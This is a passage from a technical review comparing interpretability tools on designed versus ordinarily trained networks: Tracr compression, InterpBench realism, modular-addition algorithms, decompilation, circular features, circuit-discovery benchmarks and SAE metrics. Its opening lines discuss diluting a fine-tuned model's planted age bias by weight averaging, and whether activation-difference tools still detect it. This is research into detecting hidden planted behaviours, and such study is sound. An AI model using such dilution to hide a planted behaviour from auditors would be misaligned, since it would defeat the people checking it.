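W = (1 − q) W_original + q W_fine-tuned

In one model with an age bias, the bias was about as frequent at *q* = 0.8 as in the fully fine-tuned model, and it fell below the required rate only at 0.6 or less. Medical accuracy and the naturalness of the reasoning recovered as *q* decreased. Averaging may be less effective at removing readable traces. It shrinks the change in the weights but keeps its direction, so the activation difference should point in roughly the same direction as before. Patchscope, as Minder and colleagues use it, rescales the difference before decoding it, so it could still recover much the same words.

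## Side-by-side comparisons of designed and ordinarily trained networks

A tool's score on a designed network is informative about other networks only if they resemble it in the ways that affect how the tool performs. One known difference is that planting a behaviour by narrow fine-tuning leaves readable traces in the network. Few researchers have directly compared compiled or semi-synthetic transformers with ordinarily trained ones. More have studied what gradient descent produces without a prescribed circuit, and their findings can be used to check some of the assumptions behind designed networks.

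### Squeezing a compiled transformer

Compiled transformers give every variable its own dimensions, while a trained network usually has to fit many features into a limited space. Lindner and colleagues tried to narrow this gap by compressing the residual stream of Tracr models with gradient descent. They froze the compiled layers and trained a single matrix W, which maps the original dimensions to a smaller number. Every layer writes to the smaller stream through W and reads from it through the transpose of W, much as the toy models of superposition store and retrieve their features. Training minimises

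Loss( f(x), f_W(x) ) + Σ over layers *i* of ‖h_i(x) − h_W,i(x)‖²,

where f is the compiled model, f_W is the compressed one, and h_i and h_W,i are their outputs at layer *i*. The first term rewards correct answers, and the second rewards reaching them through the same intermediate values.

The x-counting model, `frac_prevs`, has 14 dimensions, but the compressed version did the task essentially as well with 6. With fewer than 6, it did worse. Because the original variables have labels, Lindner and colleagues could see what W did with each of them. In a version with 8 dimensions, the three variables that the computation depends on ("the token is x", `is_x` and `frac_prevs`) mostly had their own dimensions. W discarded the dimensions for the other letters, which the program never uses. It stored the token positions in overlapping directions, which does little harm because only one position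 is active at a time. The directions for `is_x` and "the token is x" also partly overlapped, presumably because the two variables carry the same information.

Even a successful compression changes what an interpretability tool should find. A tool that reported a feature for "the token is a" would be right about the original network but wrong about the compressed one, although both come from the same program.

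The sorting program, `sort_unique`, caused a more serious problem. The compressed model sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the compiled model, even though the training loss penalised differences between them. Lindner and colleagues traced the discrepancy to the variable that holds each number's target position. The compiled model stores it as a one-hot code, with one dimension per position, but the compressed model seems to store it as a number along a single dimension.

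Suppose a list has five positions. The one-hot code represents positions 3 and 4 as two directions at right angles, while the numerical code represents them as the values 3 and 4 along one direction. The compiler's answer key therefore lists five features, but the compressed network has one feature of varying size. If a sparse autoencoder correctly found that one feature, it would still be scored as mostly wrong against the key.

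The compiler's labels for the circuit may still be more accurate than its labels for the features. The compiled layers run in the same order with the same weights, so the same components probably do the same jobs. But someone would have to confirm this, and compiling had made such checks unnecessary. Lindner and colleagues accept that the compiler's labels no longer provide exact ground truth, though they also see such surprises as a way to learn which codes networks tend to use.

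They could have allowed a different matrix at each layer or trained the other weights too, which might have made the models more realistic but would also have given gradient descent more freedom to depart from the program. Even the restricted version departed from the program in one of the two cases they describe. Gupta and colleagues, however, object that compression changes too little. It leaves the model's structure alone, so a component whose weights are all zero remains in the network and still does nothing.

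### Are InterpBench's transformers realistic?

Gupta and colleagues trained their semi-synthetic transformers partly to avoid this problem. They ran two main tests of how realistic the transformers were, each comparing a Tracr model, an SIIT model and an ordinarily trained network for the same task.

In the x-counting task, most of the weights in the output matrix of the Tracr model's first MLP are zero. A histogram of the same matrix in the SIIT model looks very similar to that of the ordinary network. The difference between distributions was measured with KL divergence, which is zero when they are identical.

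The second test concerns how the networks respond to a circuit-discovery tool. Gupta and colleagues ran ACDC on each network at a range of thresholds, mean-ablated the nodes that ACDC rejected, and recorded the accuracy that remained. This gives each network a curve of accuracy against threshold. They then calculated how strongly the curves of different networks correlated. On 11 randomly selected tasks, the SIIT curves consistently correlated better with the ordinary ones than the Tracr curves did. They published exact figures for an average over five tasks, which also include models trained with plain IIT, the version without the strictness loss:

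| Compared with an ordinarily trained network | KL divergence of the weights (1 task) | Correlation of the accuracy curves (5 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Tracr | 6.87 | 0.57 |
| SIIT | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| IIT | 0.12 | 0.86 |

On both measures, SIIT models are clearly closer to ordinary networks than Tracr models are. In the last row, however, IIT models look at least as realistic as SIIT models, although they failed the check on their circuits. Gupta and colleagues reasonably consider the differences between IIT and SIIT too small to support any substantial claim, but this also means that neither measure distinguishes a network with the prescribed circuit from one without it.

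Two networks can have similar weight histograms even if they implement entirely different algorithms, or if one implements none, because a histogram records how often each weight value occurs but not where. Randomly shuffling all the entries of a trained weight matrix, for example, would leave its histogram unchanged but almost certainly stop the network from working.

The accuracy curves are better evidence because they depend on what the components do. But a correlation compares the shapes of two curves and ignores their heights. A network whose accuracy falls from 100% to 80% to 60% at three thresholds correlates perfectly with one that falls from 50% to 40% to 30%. We should also expect some correlation between any two networks, since ablating more nodes generally lowers accuracy. The average accuracy after ablation across the 16 main tasks was also most similar for SIIT and ordinary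 networks, which partly addresses the concern about height.

For the five-task comparison, Gupta and colleagues made all the networks the same size as the compiled one. The models in the benchmark itself have extra attention heads, so the comparison did not cover quite the same networks that researchers use to score tools. Neither measure detected the very small gradients of SIIT models, although these gradients may have made some of the tools perform worse.

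Gupta and colleagues also found that ACDC generally recovered circuits less well from SIIT models than from Tracr models. Its AUROC over nodes was equal or higher on the Tracr version of almost every task, and its AUROC over connections was equal or higher on all but five. Ordinary networks would presumably be harder than Tracr models too, but they have no known circuits to check this against.

Researchers who use these models can easily read too much into the realism tests. Sun and Toneva, for instance, describe SIIT as turning compiled transformers into "real" ones, meaning that their weights are distributed like those of networks trained by gradient descent. Gupta and colleagues' published figures show this match for only one matrix in one task. Each model in the comparison also does only one small task, whereas a language model does many with the same weights. And nobody established which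 algorithm the ordinarily trained networks had learned, so the tests could not show whether gradient descent would have produced the prescribed circuit.

### The Clock and the Pizza

Modular addition is the task where researchers have most closely studied which algorithm gradient descent finds. Numbers wrap around as they do on a 12-hour clock, where 8 + 6 = 2. Neel Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a small transformer that had learned the task and found that it used trigonometry, placing the numbers around a circle and adding the angles of the two inputs. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call this the Clock algorithm and show that similar networks often use a different one.

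They trained networks to add numbers modulo 59. Write *p* for the modulus and w = 2πk/p for the angle between one number and the next, where the whole number *k* sets the spacing around the circle. For inputs *a* and *b*, the Clock algorithm gives each candidate answer *c* the score

cos(w(a + b − c)),

which is highest when *c* is the correct sum. Adding angles requires multiplication, because cos(w(a + b)) equals cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb). A transformer can use attention for this, since attention multiplies values by weights that themselves depend on the input.

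The other algorithm, which Zhong and colleagues call the Pizza, averages the positions of the two numbers on the circle, which gives a point inside it. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can work out the answer from the slice of the circle in which the midpoint lies. The score is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

This takes only absolute values, which an MLP with ReLU neurons can easily compute. The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre, and it makes the algorithm unreliable for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock with *k* = 1, four pairs that all add up to 4 get these scores for the correct answer:

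| Pair | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 0 and 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 5 and 11 | 1 | 0 |

The midpoint of 5 and 11 is the centre of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7, which add up to 8, is also the centre, so the Pizza gives the same result for both sums. Trained networks avoid this problem by using several circles with different spacings, because two numbers opposite each other on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

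Zhong and colleagues found the Pizza algorithm in a transformer whose attention they had fixed to be constant, so it couldn't multiply. When they restricted this network to one circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its scores, and the Clock formula about 75%. With only the largest circle, the network's accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed completely at certain differences between *a* and *b*, as the Pizza formula predicts. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4%, while a standard transformer, which behaved like the Clock, kept 100% accuracy.

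They then trained many networks with attention between the two extremes. Networks with weak attention mostly used the Pizza and those with strong attention mostly used the Clock, with a fairly sharp transition. Wider networks switched to the Clock at a higher strength of attention. Some networks may have mixed the two, using the Pizza for some circles and the Clock for others. All of them had reached perfect accuracy on the same task, so their answers could not be used to tell which method they used.

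This is a problem for semi-synthetic networks. SIIT trains a network to follow whichever algorithm its makers chose, even if the architecture would have favoured another. A programmer who wrote modular addition in RASP would probably not produce the Clock or the Pizza algorithm. After an attention head had brought the two numbers to the same position, Tracr would add them with an MLP that acts as a lookup table, with one entry for each of the 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible pairs.

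### How much do the trained solutions have in common?

Many of the networks used neither algorithm. Among one-layer transformers with perfect accuracy, 34% arranged the numbers in circles by Zhong and colleagues' criterion. The shares for networks with two, three and four layers were 10%, 12% and 6%. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve. Zhong and colleagues left those networks' algorithms for future work.

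*Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls circular structure a robust regularity across studies of modular addition, and cites *The Clock and the Pizza* in support. The networks that Zhong and colleagues analysed in detail in that paper did have circular structure, but most of their training runs did not meet their criterion for it. The criterion was strict, since the numbers had to follow an almost perfect wave along each of the first four main directions of the embedding. They also deliberately varied the strength of attention, so their runs are not a fair sample of standard transformers. Circles are probably common in the usual set-ups, but a given network may not have them.

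*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also questions how different the Clock and the Pizza are, and re-examines one of Zhong and colleagues' Pizza networks. One group of its neurons follows a wave that repeats about every 3.93 numbers (59/15), so a neuron that responds strongly to a number also responds strongly to the numbers four above and four below. Such a group narrows the answer to roughly evenly spaced candidates, and several groups with different spacings together identify one. This resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, by which the remainders after division by 3 and by 5 identify any number below 15. Neurons in a Clock network followed the same pattern.

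*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from the shapes that activations form. It argues that networks trained on modular addition tend to develop the same geometry in their output scores. The flat discs in Pizza networks are a linear projection of the torus (the surface of a ring) that the two inputs form in other networks.

Whether two networks use the same algorithm depends on the level of description. An answer key that lists components and connections would need separate versions for the Clock and the Pizza, because only the Clock multiplies through attention. A more general answer key, such as "narrow down the candidates with several periodic signals", could cover both. Benchmarks built from compiled circuits grade tools at the level of components, where these trained networks differ most.

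### Arithmetic in language models

Language models, which learn arithmetic alongside everything else, do it less systematically. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues studied several of these models and found no single procedure for adding or subtracting. They traced most of the models' accuracy to a fairly small set of neurons, each following a simple rule, such as responding when one of the numbers falls within a certain range. For 37 + 48, one neuron might raise the probability of answers in the eighties and another might raise the probability of answers that end in 5, which together make 85 the most likely answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this collection of rules a "bag of heuristics".

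In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark give a more orderly account. They found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers on a helix, which combines circles of several periods with a straight line, and proposed that the models add using a version of the Clock algorithm. The two accounts may be compatible, since neurons that read a helix could look like a collection of rules about ranges and last digits. But researchers have not agreed on how language models add two numbers, let alone on a description exact enough to serve as an answer key.

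On either account, the circuits differ from those in designed networks. Removing a necessary component from a compiled transformer ruins the answer. But if dozens of neurons each push the answer in roughly the right direction, removing one has little effect, and there may be no clear line between the circuit and the rest of the network.

### Learning a program under constraints

RASP programs would be a better model of trained networks if gradient descent tended to find such programs by itself. Compilers cannot settle whether it does, because they show only what a transformer can compute. Smolensky and colleagues hand-designed a network that shows one way a transformer could fill in symbolic templates, and they explicitly leave open whether trained language models do it the same way.

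In *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023), Dan Friedman and colleagues let gradient descent choose the program but, as Sun and Toneva explain, restricted the weights to those that correspond to a valid RASP program. Variables must be categorical and attention must be hard, so that a head selects positions outright instead of spreading its weight over them. The model concatenates the heads' outputs in the residual stream instead of adding them, which keeps each variable separate. After training, researchers can read the program off the weights.

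The known structure is usually specified before training, but here training produces it. The result shows that gradient descent can find workable programs when it is restricted to them. It is weak evidence about unconstrained networks, which can use graded attention and overlapping directions.

### Decompiling ordinary transformers

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on unconstrained networks. Earlier decompilers had worked on Tracr models, which are compiled from programs. Huang and colleagues instead trained small transformers in the normal way, each on a single algorithmic task, and then tried to turn them into programs.

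The target language, D-RASP, differs from RASP mainly in using softmax attention, so a selector can give some positions more weight than others. The first of the method's two stages rewrites the network as a program with exactly the same behaviour. For example, an attention head in the first layer can compare tokens with tokens, tokens with positions, positions with tokens, or positions with positions, and each comparison becomes a separate selector. This stage works only if a fixed linear operation can replace the layer normalisation without much change to the answers. The program has a separate variable for every path through the heads, so its length grows exponentially with the number of layers.

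The second stage shortens the program. Huang and colleagues use gradient descent to learn which parts to switch off, much as in Subnetwork Probing. Where possible, they also replace learned matrices and functions with simple ones from a library, such as "select the previous position". They count a decompilation as successful if the short program matches the network's answer on at least 90% of inputs.

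For finding the most frequent character in a string, a one-layer network gave an initial program of 56 lines, and a four-layer network gave one of 16,201,616 lines. Both shrank to equivalent three-line programs that tally the characters and pass the tally straight to the output.

They trained every network on inputs of up to about 50 tokens and tested it on inputs of up to 150, expecting that a network which had learned a short program would still work on longer inputs:

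| | Tasks | Successfully decompiled |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks, network works on longer inputs | 8 | 8 |
| Algorithmic tasks, network fails on longer inputs | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages, network works on longer inputs | 14 | 9 |
| Formal languages, network fails on longer inputs | 3 | 0 |

Each formal language is a set of strings defined by rules, such as all strings of correctly nested brackets. The network had to predict which symbols could come next.

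Some of the programs are close to what a person would write. To copy a string in which no token repeats, the network first labels each position with the token before it. It then finds the position whose label matches the current token and outputs the token there. Researchers had proposed this program for the task on theoretical grounds, and larger language models contain attention heads that do the same thing.

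The sorting program is less like its compiled counterpart. Tracr's `sort_unique` moves every number to its place at once, while the trained network writes the sorted list one number at a time. At each step, an attention head gives the most weight to numbers slightly larger than the one just written, and an MLP selects the number with the most weight. If the list is 10, 15, 4, 9 and the network has just written 9, the head gives 10 more weight than 15. When no larger number exists, the head spreads its attention widely, which the MLP uses as a signal to stop. Some difference in method is expected because the two tasks have different output formats, but the trained program depends on graded attention, which Tracr's selectors cannot express.

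Networks trained on the same kind of task did not always learn the same program. For copying strings in which no pair of neighbouring tokens repeats, Huang and colleagues extracted two different programs, only one of which needs an MLP. For brackets nested up to 4 deep, the program compares the overall frequencies of opening and closing brackets. For depths of 2 and 12, the networks weighted opening and closing brackets differently, which made the programs more complicated. Networks with different random starting weights could also yield different programs, though these were often similar in practice.

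Huang and colleagues attribute the failures to the networks rather than the method, since a network that has learned a patchwork of shortcuts has no short program to extract. This is plausible for the six tasks on which the networks failed on longer inputs, but less so for the five languages on which the network generalised and decompilation still failed. Either those networks generalise by some means other than a short program, or the method missed the program. The method can miss a program if it fails to replace the layer normalisation, as happened for brackets nested three deep, or if it cannot split an MLP into simple parts. Huang and colleagues think such misses are uncommon, but a failed decompilation alone does not show which explanation is right.

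Some of the non-generalising networks could be decompiled once the program had to match them only on inputs of the length they were trained on. Others still could not be decompiled, so their computation may be complicated even where it gives correct answers.

The success rate was also measured on favourable cases, because for each task Huang and colleagues trained networks with various settings and kept the one that performed best on longer inputs. They do not expect a whole language model to reduce to a short program, because it also has to learn grammar and facts about the world. It might contain short programs for particular tasks, a possibility they leave for future work.

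### Circles and curves in place of single directions

Designed and ordinarily trained networks also differ in what their features look like. In most artificial data, a feature is a fixed direction with a strength that varies independently of the other features. But in *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024), Joshua Engels and colleagues showed that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as a circle, and the months as another. Models can use these circles for calendar arithmetic, such as working out which day comes two days after Monday. When the researchers changed the position on the circle in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, the answers changed accordingly.

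A circle is hard to score. Suppose a model places day number *k* at the point (cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7)), so that day 0 is at (1, 0) and day 1 is at about (0.62, 0.78). A tool could report two directions, one for each coordinate, but neither means anything alone, and their strengths are far from independent because their squares always add up to 1. It could also report seven directions, one for each day. These would be easy to interpret but would hide the order of the days, which the model uses for its arithmetic. An answer key that lists one direction per feature can't represent a circle, so it can't be used to decide which report is better.

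Gupta and colleagues mention circular features as a case that does not fit the usual picture of superposition. These features mainly contradict the assumption that every feature is one-dimensional. They conflict less with the idea that features overlap, because a circle lies in a two-dimensional plane and a network could store many such planes in overlapping directions.

Curved features also occur in a much larger model. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), Wes Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model represents the number of characters in the current line as a position along a curve in a few dimensions. Dictionary methods divide this curve among a family of features, each active over part of the range. A count of recovered features would count them separately, although they are parts of one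 variable.

These examples involve days, months and counts, which have a natural order or cycle. Nobody knows what share of a language model's features are like them. Correlation between features is probably more common. SynthSAEBench simulates this correlation with guessed settings, but it still gives each feature a single fixed direction.

The compressed sorting model and the modular-addition networks also did not keep one-hot codes. The sorting model replaced five or more separate directions with a single number line, and the modular-addition networks often placed 59 numbers on a few circles. In each case, the numbers have an order that a compact code can use. Gradient descent may be less likely to replace separate directions when the categories have no such order.

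| Property | Designed networks | Ordinarily trained networks | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Mostly zero in Tracr models; dense in SIIT models | Dense | Strong for the contrast with Tracr; the published figures for SIIT cover one matrix |
| Response to ACDC | SIIT models respond much more like ordinary networks than Tracr models do | Used as the standard of comparison | Moderate: small networks with one task each |
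| Codes for variables | One-hot in Tracr models | Often numerical or circular when the values have an order | Moderate: a few small networks and some features of language models |
| Choice of algorithm | Fixed by the makers | Varies with architecture and training run | Strong for modular addition; little tested elsewhere |
| Short, readable programs | Always present in Tracr models | Found for 17 of 22 tasks on which small networks coped with longer inputs, and for none of 6 others | Moderate for small networks; untested for whole language models |
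| Arithmetic | One prescribed procedure | Many simple rules, or rotation on a helix | Disputed |
| Shape of features | Usually one fixed direction each | Some circles and curves | Strong for a few examples; unknown how common they are |

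## Whether results on designed networks carry over to language models

Designed networks differ from ordinarily trained ones in their weights, their algorithms and the shapes of their features. For someone choosing a tool, these differences matter only if they change which tools work well. Running the same tools on both kinds of network is the most direct way to check. Few researchers have done this, and the largest language model they tested has eight billion parameters, so even the best evidence doesn't cover the largest current systems.

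### Ten circuit-discovery methods on both kinds of network

In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared ten methods for finding circuits. They trained their own six-layer transformer to follow the simplified circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) from InterpBench. They also ran the methods on four language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B, leaving out those that needed too much compute.

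On the designed model, they scored each method's ranking of connections against the known circuit, using the AUROC. The language models have no answer key, so there they measured faithfulness. For a circuit C with everything outside it ablated, they calculated

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m is a difference in logits between two possible answers, N is the full network and ∅ is the network with everything ablated. If f is 1, the circuit separates the two answers as strongly as the full network does. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the average gap between f and 1 over circuits of every size, where *k* is the share of the network's connections in the circuit:

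CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

Several of the methods are variants of ones described earlier. Edge activation patching performs a separate resample ablation for every connection, which EAP and EAP-IG only estimate from gradients. Uniform gradient sampling learns which connections to keep, much like Subnetwork Probing. Information flow routes use no ablation at all and keep a connection if one component's output closely resembles the next component's input. On the IOI task, the methods scored as follows:

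| Method | Designed model, AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2 small, CMD (lower is better) | Qwen 2.5 0.5B, CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, varying activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| EAP, mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| EAP, learned constants | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| EAP, resample ablation | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG, varying inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
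| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| EAP-IG for nodes | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| EAP for nodes | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Edge activation patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Edge activation patching was the best method on GPT-2 small and the worst on the designed model, where it scored 0.28. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples, because it is slow, and that testing connections one at a time can miss their joint effects. But too few examples should push a score towards 0.5, and 0.28 is far below that. The method consistently ranked the circuit's connections below the others, and reversing its ranking would have given 0.72. A researcher who dropped the method because of the designed test would have been right to do so for Qwen 2.5, but would have lost the best method for GPT-2 small.

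On the designed model, a good method and a bad one also got the same score. EAP-IG with varying inputs, which did best on average across the language models, tied with information flow routes at 0.71. On the IOI task, information flow routes barely beat a random ranking on Qwen 2.5 and did worse than random on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1.

The published scores allow a rough calculation of how well the three rankings agree. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation:

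| Rankings compared | All ten methods | Without edge activation patching |
|---|---|---|
| Designed model and GPT-2 small | −0.03 | 0.35 |
| Designed model and Qwen 2.5 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| GPT-2 small and Qwen 2.5 | 0.47 | 0.89 |

When all ten methods are included, the designed model agrees with Qwen 2.5 better than GPT-2 small does. When edge activation patching is excluded, the two language models agree closely with each other and much less with the designed model. Ten methods are too few to estimate these correlations precisely. Random rankings also averaged an AUROC of 0.44 on the designed model instead of the expected 0.5, so differences of a few hundredths between scores mean little.

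The disagreement may also come from the measures rather than the networks. CMD is calculated with resample ablation, which favours methods that use the same ablation. That could explain why resample ablation beat mean ablation for EAP on the language models but not on the designed network. Even on a single network, the ranking can depend on the measure. *MIB* has a second measure, the area under f, which gives higher scores to circuits that do the task better than the full network. On multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1, EAP-IG for nodes came first of seven methods on this measure and sixth on CMD.

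CMD also barely reflects how well small circuits perform, and those are the ones people can read. Mueller and colleagues measure f at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. A method whose circuits were useless up to 2% of the connections and perfect from 5% would score 0.03, the same score four methods got on GPT-2 small. Calculating CMD for the designed model too would show how much of the disagreement comes from using different measures.

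### The same measure on both sides

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, avoided this problem by using one measure throughout. They ran four tools on ten InterpBench tasks and four tasks in small language models, and made every tool return a circuit as large as the reference circuit. For InterpBench, the reference is the known circuit, and for the language models it is a circuit that researchers had found by hand. They then replaced everything outside each circuit with activations from other prompts and counted how often the circuit still gave the full network's answer:

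| | EAP | EAP-IG | ACDC | Subnetwork Probing (edgewise) | Reference circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterpBench, average of ten tasks | 86.7% | 99.9% | 97.9% | 98.2% | 99.0% |
| IOI | 90.5% | 98.1% | 94.7% | 85.6% | 99.0% |
| Later year (scored on correctness) | 95.8% | 99.7% | 98.7% | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Completing Python documentation | 27.9% | 34.5% | 36.0% | 37.2% | 34.0% |
| Acronyms | 84.3% | 83.0% | 85.5% | 33.1% | 87.7% |

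EAP-IG was the best tool on all ten InterpBench tasks but on only one of the four language-model tasks. Still, choosing it because of its InterpBench results would have left a user at most 3 points behind the best tool on any of the four. Subnetwork Probing's results carried over less well. It came second on average on InterpBench but kept only a third of the answers on the acronym task. The acronym circuits consist of eight whole attention heads, and Geng and colleagues limited the tool's training, so a longer run might have done better.

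These results concern behaviour, not whether a tool found the mechanism. On InterpBench, EAP-IG's circuits reproduced more answers than the known circuit did. That does not make the known circuit wrong, partly because Geng and colleagues had to convert it from nodes to connections. They kept every outgoing connection of each node in the circuit, which in one task turned 30 connections into 587. With that many connections, it is easier for a tool to preserve the answers using a different set.

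### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

Geng and colleagues mainly asked whether a faithfulness score can be trusted to choose between two circuits. They made many circuits of equal size by swapping some of each reference circuit's connections for others. They scored each circuit's faithfulness by how closely its output probabilities matched the full network's on 100 prompts, and counted how often it gave the full network's answer on 100 other prompts. They called a pair misranked if the circuit with the better faithfulness score reproduced fewer of the network's answers.

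With resample ablation, faithfulness misranked between 0.7% and 16.3% of pairs on the InterpBench tasks and between 4.4% and 7.8% on the language-model tasks. Pooling the pairs within each group and separating out the cases where the preferred circuit lost at least 5 percentage points gives a clearer comparison:

| Ablation used for the faithfulness score | InterpBench: misranked | InterpBench: 5 points or more lost | Language models: misranked | Language models: 5 points or more lost |
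|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resample | 3.1% | 0.7% | 5.7% | 0.7% |
| Mean | 6.0% | 2.2% | 15.5% | 5.9% |
| Zero | 33.2% | 23.2% | 32.1% | 21.0% |

The order of the three ablations is the same in both groups, and the rates for zero ablation are close. For mean ablation, the rate on the designed networks is less than half the rate on the language models. The agreement on resample ablation comes partly from the method, because the count of matching answers also uses resample ablation. On the language-model tasks, half of resample ablation's misrankings involved a loss of 1 point or less, about three answers out of 300, so chance probably accounts for some of them.

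Some circuits scored higher on faithfulness than the known circuit even though they reproduced fewer answers. With resample ablation this was rare, and the average gap in answers reproduced was less than half a point in every InterpBench task. With zero ablation the gap could be much larger. In one task, 72% of the altered circuits that Geng and colleagues compared with the known circuit scored higher, yet their rate of reproducing answers was 61 points lower on average. Zero ablation is a harsh test for these networks because components outside the prescribed circuit may supply constants that the rest of the network needs.

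Among circuits the four tools found on their own, misranking under resample ablation was about twice as common on language models (18.0%) as on InterpBench (8.7%). EAP-IG had the highest rate on language models (24.4%) but the lowest on InterpBench (2.5%), while Subnetwork Probing had the lowest on language models (13.2%) and the highest on InterpBench (16.2%). EAP-IG's rate on InterpBench was low because nearly all its circuits there reproduced every answer, so most pairs were tied and could not be misranked.

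Geng and colleagues trace misranking to what they call context distortion. Ablating everything outside a circuit changes the inputs to the components inside it, and these unusual inputs may impair one circuit more than another. For 100 misranked pairs, they restored randomly selected signals from the full network, trying up to 50 selections per pair. This corrected the ranking in 47 of 50 InterpBench cases and 49 of 50 language-model cases, including on prompts not used in the search. The restored signals may have supplied information that the circuits could not compute themselves, so the corrections do not prove that the better circuit is closer to the real mechanism. But the same fault seems to occur in both kinds of network, which makes designed networks useful for studying it.

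Geng and colleagues acknowledge that their criterion for the better circuit also measures behaviour. A circuit can give the same answers as the full network by a different method. Their experiments therefore show that two measures of behaviour can conflict, but not how often faithfulness fails to identify the true mechanism.

### Patterns that artificial activations reproduce

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that sparse autoencoder (SAE) results on SynthSAEBench transfer to language models because they reproduce five patterns known from language-model SAEs. These include the opposite strengths of Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit SAEs, the similar performance of BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs, the trade-off between precision and recall, and the advantage of supervised probes.

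The argument is somewhat persuasive, since the generator contains no language and still produces a familiar ranking of SAE types. But earlier studies had already reported all five patterns. Reproducing a known result is weaker evidence than predicting a new one, because artificial data can be set up in many ways and researchers are more likely to keep a set-up that behaves as they expect. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say they do not know how to set the number of features, their correlation, their hierarchy or their overlap to match a language model. They also warn that real networks may have properties nobody has thought to simulate.

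Some patterns would probably appear in almost any data. Supervised methods usually beat unsupervised ones when the labels are good, and any imperfect detector finds more true cases by accepting more false ones. The rankings of SAE types are more informative but less reliable, because Matryoshka SAEs came last in Korznikov and colleagues' runs on the same data.

*MIB* independently found that SAEs did worse than a supervised method, but they also did worse than the ordinary dimensions of the activation vector. Besides circuits, Mueller and colleagues tested how well methods locate a variable, such as the correct answer to a multiple-choice question, inside a language model's activations. They swapped the supposed variable between two inputs and checked whether the output changed as predicted. For the answer variable in Gemma 2, on easy science questions, the prediction held 88% of the time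 with a supervised method that learns its own directions, 82% with ordinary dimensions, and 70% with SAE latents, averaged over layers.

The supervised method did best, as SynthSAEBench would suggest. It is more surprising that SAEs had no overall advantage over plain dimensions in the language models. SynthSAEBench gives its features random directions, so no single dimension corresponds to a feature and an SAE should have a clear advantage. Mueller and colleagues' method may disadvantage SAEs, because it does not swap whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. If that does not explain the result, the artificial data make SAEs look more useful than they are.

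A better test of transfer would be to find a new improvement on artificial data, then check whether it also holds on a language model. The changes Claude found in Chanin's experiment would be suitable candidates.

### Using known features to test the metrics

Confirming such a gain is difficult because the language-model metrics are themselves in doubt. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin examined six metrics from SAEBench, the usual set of tests for SAEs on language models:

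- Sparse probing trains a classifier on a few latents and checks whether it can detect a concept, such as French text.
- The sae-probes variant does the same with 113 datasets instead of 5.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the latents most related to one class, such as a profession, and checks whether only that class becomes harder to detect.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) trains a classifier on biased data, for example with only male doctors, and checks whether removing latents for gender corrects it.
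- Automated interpretation has one language model describe a latent and another predict from the description when it will be active.
- RAVEL changes one attribute of an entity, such as a city's country, and checks whether its other attributes stay the same.

Artificial activations make it possible to test a metric against the truth. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench data and built artificial versions of sparse probing, TPP and SCR. If a metric is valid, SAEs that have recovered the true directions better should get higher scores. The table gives rank correlations with the MCC, the average cosine between learned and true directions:

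| Metric | Few latents used or removed | Many latents used or removed |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features (1 and 16 latents) | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combinations of features (1 and 16 latents) | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| TPP (10 and 500 latents) | −0.03 | 0.60 |
| SCR (10 and 500 latents) | 0.65 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing passed. TPP failed at its standard setting of 10 latents, where its scores were unrelated to the quality of the directions. SCR looks acceptable at 10 latents, but even at that setting it ranked a perfect SAE, built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. At 500 latents, better SAEs tended to get worse scores. Automated interpretation and RAVEL could not be tested, because artificial features have no meaning in words and there is no language model to produce an answer.

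Checks on SAEs for real language models also counted against TPP and SCR. With 500 latents removed, both scores fell as training went on, which would imply that training makes an SAE worse. At the standard setting, repeated runs of TPP on one unchanged SAE gave very different scores. The agreement between results on artificial data and on language models is better evidence of transfer than the five patterns, because Chanin had two separate reasons to reject each metric.

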